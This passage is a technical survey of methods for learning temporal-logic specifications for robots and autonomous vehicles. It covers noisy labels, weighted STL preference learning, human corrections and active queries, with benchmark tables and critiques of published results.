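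| Tasks | Tool | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,595 | Scarlet | 74% | 4.2 s |
| All 15,595 | Bolt | 92% | 2.1 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Graphics processor | 99% | 2.5 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Bolt | 93% | 2.6 s |

These tools solve most of the benchmark in seconds despite the worst-case hardness, but some kinds of task are still difficult. In one group of 500 tasks, the learner had to separate a single accepted trace from many rejected ones that differed from it in only a few values. Scarlet solved 3 of these tasks and Bolt solved 304. On rules of the form "F a and F b and F c", the form used to specify which pieces must be on the dinner table, Bolt solved 60% and Scarlet 72%.

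According to Neider and Roy's survey, solver-based methods handle arbitrary formulas but scale poorly, while enumeration scales better but typically does not guarantee a minimal formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses both in a learning algorithm that queries people.

In all these benchmarks, a task counts as solved when the tool finds any formula that separates the traces, even if it differs from the formula that generated them.

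### Wrong labels

An exact learner treats every label as correct. If a person rejects one good dinner trace by mistake, the learner must find a formula that also rejects it, and that formula is usually larger and stranger. If the same trace is labeled both accepted and rejected, no formula fits.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) handles this with MaxSAT, a version of satisfiability in which some constraints are optional. The constraints that define the operators stay mandatory, but those that require the formula to match the traces' labels become optional, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. The user sets the share of traces that may be misclassified, and the learner returns the smallest formula within that tolerance. With 40 traces and a tolerance of 5%, the formula may misclassify up to two.

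The tolerance has to be small compared with both groups of traces. If only 10% of the traces are rejected and the tolerance is 15%, the formula "true" is an acceptable answer, because it misclassifies only the rejected traces.

### Misread traces

When the traces may be wrong, Fahim and colleagues work with groups of possible traces. For each possible trace, they add a variable indicating whether the learner relies on it, and the formula must correctly classify every trace the learner relies on. The learner should rely on at least one trace from each group, but this constraint is optional, and the solver minimises the number of groups that break it.

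The groups grow quickly with the number of errors allowed. A trace with three propositions and ten steps has 30 true-or-false values. Allowing one error gives a group of 31 traces, and allowing four gives almost 32,000.

One test used a heating and cooling system with the rule G ((hot and occupied) → X AC), which requires the air conditioning to be on at the next step whenever the room is hot and occupied. Fahim and colleagues corrupted one variable in part of each trace and allowed a misclassification rate of 25%. They compared their method with Flie, the MaxSAT learner for wrong labels, and with a modified version of Flie that, like their method, let the user name propositions that the formula had to contain.

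| Corrupted variable | Flie | Modified Flie | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | (not hot) U X hot | G (AC → F occupied) | G (AC → occupied) |
| hot, steps 1–4 | F AC and not AC | G (AC → occupied) | G (AC → occupied) |
| occupied, steps 2–3 | X hot | AC → G occupied | G (AC → occupied) |
| occupied, steps 3–4 | F AC and not AC | (F AC) U occupied | ((F occupied U AC) → AC) → G AC |

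Fahim and colleagues' formulas are all incorrect, though the researchers consider them closer to the true rule. G (AC → occupied) reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. A controller could satisfy it by never turning on the air conditioning, even in a hot, crowded room. Their formula in the last row has little in common with the true rule.

They also tried six common patterns and again recovered none of them exactly. For F x₀, which requires x₀ to be true at some point, all three learners returned x₀, which requires it to be true at the first step. On three of the six patterns, their method and modified Flie gave the same formula, so much of the improvement over the original Flie may come from telling the learner which propositions matter. The new method was also slower. It took between 6 and 73 seconds on the air-conditioning tests, while modified Flie took less than 3.

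### What hardness means for templates

A template avoids these hardness results when it limits the number of choices, as one with a fixed number of blanks does. With 20 propositions, for example, "(not _) U _" has 400 possible fillings, which a computer can test almost instantly.

Finding the shortest formula is also NP-complete for an open-ended list of clauses, like the one Shah and colleagues used for the dinner table, when the number of pieces and traces can grow. Suppose one accepted trace contains every piece, and three rejected traces lack the plate and bowl, the bowl and fork, and the fork and knife respectively. Finding the shortest list of "eventually" rules that rejects all three is the same problem as choosing the fewest people so that every team is represented. One answer is "F bowl and F fork", because each rejected trace lacks the bowl or the fork, and no single rule rejects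 all three.

But finding the strictest list of clauses is easy. The learner keeps every clause that all the accepted traces satisfy, which takes one check per clause and trace. No other list from the template can accept all those traces and reject more. The likelihood used by Shah and colleagues also favors stricter formulas, but their learner still has to search because it allows for mistakes and weighs different orderings. A learner can therefore avoid the hard search by not requiring a small formula, but it may then treat habits, such as putting the fork before the spoon, as requirements.

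A template can also rule out small formulas that fit for the wrong reason. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, give the example of a developer who hopes to learn a rule such as G (a → F b), but gets "a or not b" because it is the smallest formula that separates the traces. Their tool, GR1Mine, uses the GR(1) template, which is common in hardware and robotics. A GR(1) formula requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. The assumptions and guarantees can each include conditions that hold at the start, always, or infinitely often.

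GR1Mine builds these temporal patterns into its encoding, so the solver only has to find the combination of propositions for each place. When one arrangement of the template fails, the solver reuses what it has learned on the next. Kouteili and colleagues compared GR1Mine with ATLAS, a general LTL learner that accepts restrictions on the form of the formula. Each task had 20 accepted and 20 rejected traces and a three-minute limit.

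| Learner | Solved of 60 GR(1) tasks | Solved of 60 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GR1Mine | 60 | 38 |
| ATLAS, no template | 33 | 18 |
| ATLAS with GR(1) template | 22 | 1 |

Adding the template made ATLAS perform worse. ATLAS still searches the general space of formulas and uses the template only as a filter, although Neider and Gavran had noted that users can easily add templates to a solver encoding as extra constraints. The comparison is not entirely fair. ATLAS does not support optional parts, so its template left out the conditions on the start and those that always hold, and may have allowed no formula that fitted some of the tasks.

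## Learning which requirements matter more from pairwise preferences

A passenger in a self-driving car may consider two stops at a stop sign equally legal but much prefer the one where the car brakes early and gently. Accept and reject labels cannot record this preference because both stops get the same label, and a true-or-false formula cannot express it because both stops satisfy the formula. If the passenger accepts ten stops, the labels are consistent with all 3.6 million possible rankings of them, and the first comparison between two stops rules out half of those rankings.

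A comparison of two runs does not show whether either is acceptable, so the first methods below start from a rule that someone has already written. They then use comparisons to learn a person's preferences among the runs that satisfy the rule.

The robustness of an STL formula already ranks acceptable runs, but nobody chose that ranking. If a car must keep two metres from a pedestrian and stay below a speed limit, robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so a metre of distance counts as much as a metre per second of speed.

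### Weights on the parts of a formula

Weighted STL attaches a positive number to each part of an "and" or an "or", and to each time step of an "always" or "eventually". It multiplies the robustness of each part by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum. For two requirements joined by "and", with margins r₁ and r₂, the score is

min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂).

Run A has margins of 3 and 1, and run B has margins of 1 and 2.

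| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | min(3, 1) = 1 | min(1, 2) = 1 | tie |
| (1, 2) | min(3, 2) = 2 | min(1, 4) = 1 | A |
| (2, 1) | min(6, 1) = 1 | min(2, 2) = 2 | B |

If a person prefers A, the weights (2, 1) must be wrong. A scores higher exactly when w₂ is greater than w₁, so this answer rules out every weighting in which w₁ is greater. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

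In an "and", a smaller weight gives a requirement more influence, because the smallest product decides the score and a small weight makes a product small. Someone who prefers A seems to care more about the first requirement, where A does better, so that requirement has the smaller weight. In an "or", the largest product decides the score, so a larger weight means more influence.

Positive weights cannot make a negative number positive. The method's safety guarantee is therefore that a run that violates the formula scores below every run that satisfies it with some margin, whatever the weights and whatever the person answered.

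The guarantee does not help to choose between two violations, where the weights have the opposite effect. With weights (1, 2), a run that breaks only the first requirement, by 1, scores −1, and a run that breaks only the second, by 1, scores −2. So if a learner infers from acceptable runs that the first requirement matters more, its weights will penalize breaking that requirement less than breaking the second by the same amount.

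### Stop signs and pedestrian crossings

Some drivers prefer an illegal rolling stop to a full stop. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether weighted STL could learn driving preferences without learning to break traffic rules. They simulated 100 legal runs at a stop sign and 100 at a pedestrian crossing, then asked eight participants which run they preferred in each of 50 pairs per scenario.

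The stop sign requirement was hard to weight because a car cannot be more than fully stopped. "Speed equals zero" therefore has a robustness of at most zero, and multiplying zero by a weight leaves it unchanged. The researchers replaced this requirement with a signal that equals plus infinity if the car obeys the stop sign and minus infinity if it does not. On legal runs, the infinite value never determines the minimum, so the other requirements set the score.

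Their learner tried 1,000 random weightings to find the one that ordered the most pairs correctly. The researchers trained it on 35 pairs, tested its predictions on the other 15, and repeated this for ten random splits. They compared it with two standard methods that use numerical features of the runs: a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the difference between two scores, and a support vector machine, a type of classifier. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with one participant's data, where each method trained only on legal runs and then chose between a legal and an illegal run.

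| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian | Chose legal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

On ordinary preferences, the three methods performed about equally well at the stop sign, and weighted STL was slightly ahead at the crossing. Weighted STL's arithmetic guarantees its 100% in the last column. The other methods can learn to avoid violations from examples. After the researchers added 50 pairs of legal and illegal runs to the training data, Bradley–Terry chose the legal run 87% of the time and the support vector machine always did. The guarantee is most useful when examples of violations are scarce.

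### When answers conflict

A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No score can match all three answers, so a learner that maximizes the number of correctly ordered pairs will match only two. No weights can match a preference for a rolling stop either, so that answer doesn't affect which weights the learner chooses.

People also change their minds. In the stop-sign scenario, participants answered every question twice, and all the methods were less accurate for participants who answered less consistently. This is partly unavoidable, because if someone reverses a fifth of their answers the second time, no fixed ranking can match more than 90% of all their answers.

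Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues dealt with inconsistency through probability in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They put weighted robustness into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the likelihood

P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In the earlier example, the weights (1, 2) give A a one-point lead and a 73% chance of being chosen, while the weights (2, 1) give A a 27% chance. If these are the only two candidates and they start out equally probable, one answer in favour of A raises the probability of (1, 2) to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. An answer against A then lowers it back to 73%, and neither candidate is eliminated.

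The size of the weights now matters because it sets how consistently people are assumed to prefer the higher-scoring run. The weights (10, 20) rank runs exactly as (1, 2) do, but they give A a ten-point lead and make an answer in favour of B almost impossible. In simulations, a model that assumed near-perfect consistency matched the answers it was trained on but predicted new ones poorly. For their human study, Karagulle and colleagues scaled the weights so that even in the closest pair, the higher-scoring run had at least a 64% chance of being preferred.

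Professional racing drivers recorded 17 legal runs for each of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Eleven participants then sat in a driving simulator and answered at most 12 questions per scenario. The program chose the questions by their expected information gain. One participant's overtaking data had to be discarded, which left 21 cases. The most probable weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to three further questions.

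Agreement on the further questions rose to 86% when the learner was at least 99% confident in its weights. It was less confident in four cases, and in three of those it matched at most one of the three answers, so low confidence was a useful warning. The further questions compared the learner's top-ranked run with its lowest-ranked run, its middle-ranked run and a random one. They therefore tested whether the learner had found a run the person liked, but did little to test the rest of the ranking.

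### Finding the best weights exactly

Random sampling can miss the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a problem that standard solvers can solve exactly.

The difficulty is that weights multiply each other when operators are nested. In "always (keep your distance and keep below the limit)", the distance margin at step 3 is multiplied by the weight of step 3 and by the weight of the distance requirement. Both are unknown. Constraints that contain such products are called multilinear, and they are hard for solvers. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

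log(u₃ × w₁ × r₁) = log u₃ + log w₁ + log r₁.

The margin r₁ comes from the recorded run, so its logarithm is a known number, and the constraint is linear in the logarithms of the weights. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the same term still attains each minimum or maximum.

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the method first prunes the formula separately for each run. Suppose a robot must visit region A or region B, and a run enters A with a margin of 1 but misses B by 5. Its score is max(w₁ × 1, w₂ × (−5)), which equals w₁ for any positive weights, so the method can delete the part about B. For a satisfying run, it deletes every part of the formula whose robustness is zero or negative. For a violating run, it keeps only the negative parts, takes their absolute values, and swaps minimum and maximum. Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning never changes a run's score.

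The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables indicate which term attains each minimum or maximum and which pairs are correctly ordered. The solver maximises the number of correctly ordered pairs.

Karagulle and colleagues first applied this method to a robot that had to visit A or B within ten seconds and reach a third region within the next ten, while avoiding an unsafe area. They made up preferences over five pairs of runs, then reversed one preference, then all five. Each of the three sets led to a different path, so the method responds to small changes in the preferences. Because the preferences were made up, the experiment does not show that anyone would like the resulting paths.

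They also propose learning weights from demonstrations by maximising the demonstrations' total score. But raising a weight never lowers the score of a run that satisfies the specification. Without a penalty on large weights, setting every weight to its upper limit is therefore always an optimal solution, and those weights rank runs exactly as ordinary robustness does.

### Ranking Formula 1 drivers

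The larger test used finishing orders from the Monza Grand Prix. A ranking of 20 cars gives 190 pairwise comparisons, so the same programme applies. Karagulle and colleagues wrote a formula with five parts, covering completed laps, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. They learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested them on the 2025 race. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, alongside the average result of random sampling.

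| Formula and cars | Sampling, training | Sampling, test | Solver, training | Solver, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Full, all cars | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver always fitted the training races better, but it beat the average of random sampling on the test race in only one of the four comparisons. It overfitted badly in the last row. Better optimisation did not reliably give better predictions, although a single test race is weak evidence. The solver also had a four-hour limit, so even its training results may not be the best possible.

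Karagulle and colleagues read the learned weights as a guide to what wins races. Among cars that finished, starting position mattered most and completed laps least. When they included cars that retired or never started, lap times mattered most, followed by completed laps. The change makes sense, since retired cars complete fewer laps. But the 2024 driving paper had warned that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the operator it belongs to.

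### Rankings that no weights can produce

Sometimes no choice of weights can express what a person wants. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two requirements and four runs, whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). With the score min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂), the ranking changes only when the ratio w₂/w₁ crosses 16, 4, 1, 1/4 or 1/16, so the weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings. (The paper counts seven, but two of the swaps happen together at a ratio of 1.) No weights rank both the first and last runs above the two more balanced ones, so the learner cannot represent a preference for runs that excel at one requirement.

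Writing the same rule twice, as "rule or rule", removes this limit without changing which runs the formula accepts. Each copy has its own weights, and the score is the larger of two minimums, which can produce all 24 rankings. "Rule and rule" also accepts the same runs and adds as many weights, but it produces no new rankings because the smaller of two minimums is itself a minimum.

Researchers have changed their formulas with this in mind. In the 2024 driving study, they added limits on acceleration that any reasonable run satisfies, only to give the learner more weights to adjust. The Formula 1 formula includes a requirement to start no lower than 20th, which almost every driver meets.

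### Learning the goals as well as their order

All of these weighted methods need an expert to write the formula first, as Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge. The safety guarantee covers only what the expert wrote. If the formula has a rule for pedestrians but none for cyclists, the car can learn from a person's answers to pass cyclists too closely.

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer the goals themselves. Their example is a bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that it start with tulips and then pollinate another type. The worst outcome is pollinating nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Two outcomes rank in between, and the supervisor considers them incomparable: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids. A numerical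 score cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order.

The learner receives pairs of traces with one of three answers: one is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It returns a finite automaton in which each state has a rank, together with a partial order over the ranks. To build it, the algorithm

1. groups traces that the person considers equally good and gives each group a rank;
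2. arranges all the traces in a tree, where traces share a branch for as long as they are identical;
3. merges states of the tree, and undoes any merge that would force traces of different ranks into the same state.

For example, the states after "tulips" and "tulips, tulips" can merge, because whatever the robot does next leads to the same rank from either one. Merging lets the automaton rank traces that nobody has compared.

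Finding the smallest automaton that fits the comparisons is NP-complete. Rahmani and Fu prove hardness by treating accept and reject labels as a special case of preferences, in which every accepted trace is preferred to every rejected one and traces with the same label are equally good. Their algorithm is fast, but they guarantee the right answer only if the comparisons include enough informative pairs to distinguish all the states and ranks.

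They tested it on answers generated from the true bee-robot automaton. With 100 random traces, it recovered the automaton in 3 of 10 trials. With 200 traces, it succeeded in 6 trials when they compared each trace with a third of the others, and in 9 when they compared it with half. The last setting takes at least 10,000 comparisons, compared with 12 questions per scenario in the driving simulator. The algorithm also assumes that every answer is correct, so it cannot discount contradictory ones.

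## Revising a learned rule after corrections and counterexamples

A correction gives the learner more to go on than a comparison between two finished runs, because the change points to what was wrong.

Suppose a robot puts down the glass and then the plate, passes its arm over the centrepiece on the way, and stops without placing the mug. If the person only rejects this attempt, the reason could be a rule about the order of the glass and the plate, a rule about avoiding the centrepiece, or a rule about placing the mug. Only the ordering rule changes its truth value if the person instead swaps the order of the glass and the plate and changes nothing else.

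| Candidate rule | Robot's attempt: glass, then plate | After the swap: plate, then glass |
|---|---|---|
| F mug | false | false |
| (not glass) U plate | false | true |
| G clear | false | false |

Joining these clauses with "and" gives eight possible rules, including the empty one that accepts everything. The rejection eliminates only the empty rule. If the learner takes the swap to mean that the corrected run is acceptable, the only rule left is (not glass) U plate by itself. If it takes the swap to mean only that the new order is better, the ordering clause belongs in the rule and the other two stay open, which leaves four rules. The second reading is safer, because the first drops the mug requirement, and the person may have fixed the most annoying mistake first and still want a mug.

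### How people correct robots

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, interpret corrections cautiously, assuming only that the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their learner returns a numerical value function, not a formula. It worked much better when it compared the two paths moment by moment than when it compared them as wholes. When it had to infer where the object should go, its average error, measured as a divergence from the true goal, was 0.07 with moment-by-moment comparison and 0.70 with whole-path comparison.

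The timing of a correction was also informative. A learner that assumed the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in could predict the moment of intervention to within about a second on average. Timing could help a learner that infers formulas, too. If the robot puts the glass on a table with no plate, it permanently violates (not glass) U plate, whereas it can still add a missing mug later. Someone who steps in at that moment is probably objecting to the order.

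People also correct moves that were fine and let mistakes pass. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the rest. People with the competent arm corrected 9.8% of the moves that would have succeeded and missed 2.8% of those that would have failed. Those with the incompetent arm corrected 2.0% of the good moves and missed 11.3% of the bad ones. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

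A learner should therefore be careful about treating silence as approval. These rates imply that about a quarter of the incompetent arm's uncorrected moves would have failed, compared with 1% of the competent arm's. (The paper gives 4% and 7%, which do not follow from its other figures, and advises more caution about silence when the robot is competent.)

### Proposing a formula and waiting for a counterexample

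A person can also correct the rule itself. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, give a procedure for this:

1. Find the smallest formula that agrees with every example so far.
2. Ask whether it is exactly the intended rule.
3. If it is not, obtain a counterexample, which is a trace that the formula wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. Add it to the examples and return to step 1.

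The table shows one way the loop could reach the rule (not glass) U plate. A proposition with "not" in front counts as size 1, as in Camacho and McIlraith.

| Proposed formula | Size | Counterexample | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 1 | {}, {plate}, {plate, glass} | acceptable |
| not glass | 1 | {}, {glass}, {plate, glass} | unacceptable |
| X plate | 2 | {}, {}, {plate}, {plate, glass} | acceptable |
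| X not glass | 2 | {}, {}, {glass}, {plate, glass} | unacceptable |
| (not glass) U plate | 3 | none | |

Each counterexample eliminates at least the formula it refutes, so the loop always ends, although the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the target. In practice, the loop took far fewer rounds. Six small formulas needed 5 to 11 examples each and at most half a second. For larger targets, the number of examples grew roughly in line with the formula's size, but the search slowed sharply beyond size 8.

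In these tests, a program that knew the target, not a person, compared it with each proposal and generated a trace on which they differed. A person doing this would have to read "X not glass", realise that it is wrong, and think of a way of setting the table that proves it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* objects that non-experts may lack the formal expertise this requires.

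It is easier to let the robot act on the formula and have people correct what they see. A robot that follows "X not glass" may wait a step and then put the glass down first, which anyone watching can correct. But this method mostly exposes rules that are too loose, because nobody has a reason to correct a robot that follows the false rule about the fork and the spoon.

Finding a rule that is too strict usually requires asking people which parts they care about. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) built an interface that does this for lists of instructions, where people tend to give too much detail. In their example, a nurse tells a robot to collect some medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it will still go to the room first, because that step comes before the handover in the list. In temporal logic, the last two steps amount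 to F (room and F handover), but the nurse only needs F handover.

The interface first removes steps that later steps already imply, and users can put back any that matter to them. For each remaining step, it then asks whether the user cares about the action or only its result. It also lets users relax the order of the steps. In a crowdsourcing study, the interface helped people refine their original instructions.

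### Adding a requirement to a demonstrated skill

Sometimes the user knows what is missing and can write it down. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), a robot learns a movement from a demonstration and the user then adds a requirement in LTL. A neural network adjusts the movement to minimise

imitation loss + η × constraint loss,

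where η sets how much the requirement matters. The imitation loss is the average squared distance from the demonstration. The constraint loss is zero if the movement satisfies the formula. Otherwise it measures the shortfall, much like negative robustness with the sign flipped: the largest shortfall at any step for "always", and the smallest for "eventually". The network actually uses smooth approximations of the largest and smallest values, so that small changes in the movement always show which way to improve.

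The published loss for "until" doesn't require the second event to happen. A robot could therefore satisfy "no glass until plate" by placing neither, which violates the standard definition. None of the experiments used this operator.

The first four rows of the table come from randomly generated two-dimensional curves and the last two from a physical robot with two arms.

| Requirement | Constraint loss without it | Constraint loss with it | Imitation loss without it | Imitation loss with it |
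|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Visit two objects | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Pouring | 0.0833 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0293 |
| Reaching | 0.1143 | 0.0104 | 0.0059 | 0.0710 |

Innes and Ramamoorthy describe the constraint loss as almost completely minimised in all four curve tasks, but adding the speed limit hardly changed it.

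In the pouring task, the robot had to tip rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The researchers controlled it remotely with virtual reality controllers and often tipped the cup too early. They added the requirement "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container", written as an "always" rule that the cup must be upright whenever it is far from the container. The new movement delayed the tipping, but it also brought the cup close to the container sooner, which satisfies the formula just as well. In the reaching task, they took a demonstration of reaching for a red cube and added requirements to avoid a purple bowl and visit a green cube, neither of which the demonstration had shown.

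The network can also train on counterexamples generated during training. Before each update, a search shifts objects' positions slightly to find a layout where the current movement breaks the rule. On layouts the network had not seen, this training reduced the constraint loss for staying within a band from 0.0022 to 0.0002, with smaller gains on the other tasks.

The researchers gave the demonstrations and wrote the formulas themselves, so these experiments do not show that other users could do the same.

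### Explanations in plain English

Someone who cannot write LTL may still be able to explain the rule in words. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) combines an English explanation with acceptable traces. Its tool, Janaka, prompts a language model (GPT-4 in the reported tests) for five formulas and scores each by how well it fits the traces. If none scores well enough, Janaka blanks out random parts of the best ones and uses a solver to fill the gaps with the highest-scoring replacements.

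In each of 17 cases, Gupta and colleagues started from a known formula, generated traces from it and wrote the explanation by hand. They judged 16 of the final formulas sufficient to express the original intent, and found that the solver had improved 12 of the language model's formulas. The language model produced nothing useful without the explanation, and the solver found nothing useful in the time allowed without the language model's formula to start from.

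One case shows how a repair can fix one mistake and introduce another. The rule was that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires:

G (login → X (active U (logout or expired))).

The language model began its formula with F instead of G, which makes the formula true of any log that has at least one step where nobody logs in. The solver replaced F with G, but also changed the X to G. The repaired formula rejects a log in which a user logs in, logs out and never returns, because it requires every later step to lead to another logout or expiry. The researchers still graded it 4.25 out of 5, up from 0.75.

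One of the tool's two scoring methods encourages this kind of error. It scores an "always" formula by adding up its values at successive steps, so putting one "always" inside another can raise the score. No sample trace contained a user who stayed away after logging out, so nothing in the data counted against the stricter formula. By the researchers' own grades, this method improved three of the five cases the paper presents in detail, left one unchanged and made one worse.

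### Editing a formula or learning it again

These results suggest that editing is much easier than starting from nothing when the current formula is nearly right. Non-programmers also have some experience with editing. According to *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021), tools for them typically let users delete, move or copy individual commands. *REX* (2024) describes an earlier system that automatically edits a social robot's program to accept good interactions and reject bad ones. In *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024), a person can interrupt a running program and explain the problem in words. A language model then uses the trace so far to restore the information about completed steps that the repaired program needs.

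When the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", a counterexample shows which kind of edit to make. If the formula accepts a bad trace, the learner must make it stricter, for instance by adding a clause. If the formula rejects a good trace, adding clauses cannot help, and the learner must drop or weaken every clause that the trace violates. For example, if a good trace violates only "fork before spoon", that is the clause to drop or weaken.

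A small edit to a rule's formula can greatly change the behaviour it allows. Replacing G with F in the login rule, for example, changes one symbol but removes nearly all of the restriction. A better measure of an edit's size is the number of plausible traces whose verdict it reverses.

Relearning the formula from all the stored examples avoids building on an early mistake, but the new formula may look nothing like the previous one. In the glass example, one counterexample replaced a rule about the plate with a rule about the glass, so a person would have to recheck anything they had already checked. Instead of solving the problem again each time, the learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* keeps a list of all the formulas within a size limit that fit the examples, and crosses off those that each new label rules out. For target formulas of size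 7, this took 8.8 seconds, compared with 22.4 for a solver-based version, but the list can run to millions of formulas.

A sensible policy is to try a small edit to the rule first and test the result on every stored trace. If no small edit fits all the traces, or if a new correction undoes the previous edit, the rule's basic form is probably wrong and the system should relearn the rule.

### When the correction is mistaken

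Suppose someone corrects a run by swapping the fork and spoon out of habit, although either order is fine. The corrected run is still acceptable, so a learner that uses only that run loses little. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that unnecessary corrections do less harm than missed ones. But a learner that also treats the original run as unacceptable will infer a false rule about the order of the cutlery. A learner should therefore trust the corrected run more than the implied rejection of the original.

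Like other exact learners, Camacho and McIlraith's loop treats every label as correct, so one false rejection permanently eliminates the true rule.

A learner that tolerates a set share of misclassified traces may not revise its rule after a genuine correction. Suppose the current rule fits 40 traces and the tolerance is 5%. Each genuine correction adds one faulty run, which the rule wrongly accepts, and one repaired run, which it rightly accepts. The rule misclassifies 1 trace in 42 after one correction and 2 in 44 after two. Both are within the tolerance, so the person has to make the same correction a third time before the learner changes the rule. Giving corrections more weight than ordinary labels would solve this, but it would also make mistaken corrections more harmful.

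Sensor errors are especially damaging because the two runs in a correction are so similar. When the robot places the glass first and the person swaps the order, the traces might be

{}, {glass}, {plate, glass} and {}, {plate}, {plate, glass}.

Fahim and colleagues' method can allow for one wrong value in each sequence. If one value in each could be wrong, both sequences might really have been {}, {}, {plate, glass}, with the plate and glass arriving together, and they would then give no evidence about order.

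Doubtful feedback is safer to use for ranking candidate formulas than for eliminating them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* tested this with verbal hints from a simulated teacher. When the learner used the hints only for ranking, incorrect ones never stopped it from finding the right formula, because that formula stayed on the list and correct labels could move it back to the top.

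## Asking people questions that separate candidate rules

People who correct a robot respond to whatever it happens to do, which may have nothing to do with what is still unclear. A learner can get more information from each answer if it finds an execution on which its candidate formulas disagree and asks whether that execution is acceptable.

Research on learning automata uses both membership queries, which ask about a single trace, and equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed rule is exactly the intended one and, if it isn't, request a trace that proves it. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses both to learn finite automata, in what Bartocci and colleagues describe as a cooperative game between a learner and a teacher.

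Membership queries are much easier for people to answer than equivalence queries, because a person only has to watch a run and judge it. To answer an equivalence query, they have to work out everything a formula allows. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) note that in earlier work people could not use formal specifications to check even simple robot behaviours. Camacho and McIlraith's loop depends on equivalence queries, but Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* does not use them.

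### Comparing a formula with its rivals

Their learner works on LTLf formulas as follows:

1. Ask the person to label a few initial traces.
2. List every formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the labels, and take a smallest one as the hypothesis.
3. Choose another formula from the list, called the rival, and look for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the two formulas mean the same, so delete the rival without asking anything.
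4. Otherwise, ask the person to label the trace, and delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is one of them, the rival takes its place.
5. Return to step 3 until no rivals are left, then add larger formulas and continue.

Roy and Huang illustrate this with a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to be followed by a later delivery, with no other pickup in between:

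G (pickup → X ((not pickup) U deliver)).

The user first accepts the trace {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, where both events happen at once. Many formulas are consistent with these two labels. The table lists five of them and shows which of two further traces each one accepts.

| Formula | {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} | {pickup}, {}, {deliver} |
|---|---|---|
| X deliver | reject | reject |
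| F X deliver | accept | accept |
| G (pickup → X deliver) | reject | reject |
| G (pickup → F X deliver) | accept | accept |
| G (pickup → X ((not pickup) U deliver)) | reject | accept |

At one point, the hypothesis is G (pickup → F X deliver), which allows a second pickup before the delivery, and the rival is the true rule. The learner asks about the first trace in the table. The user rejects it, which eliminates two of the five formulas and makes the true rule the hypothesis. To compare it with G (pickup → X deliver), the learner would ask about the second trace. The user would accept that trace, leaving only the true rule.

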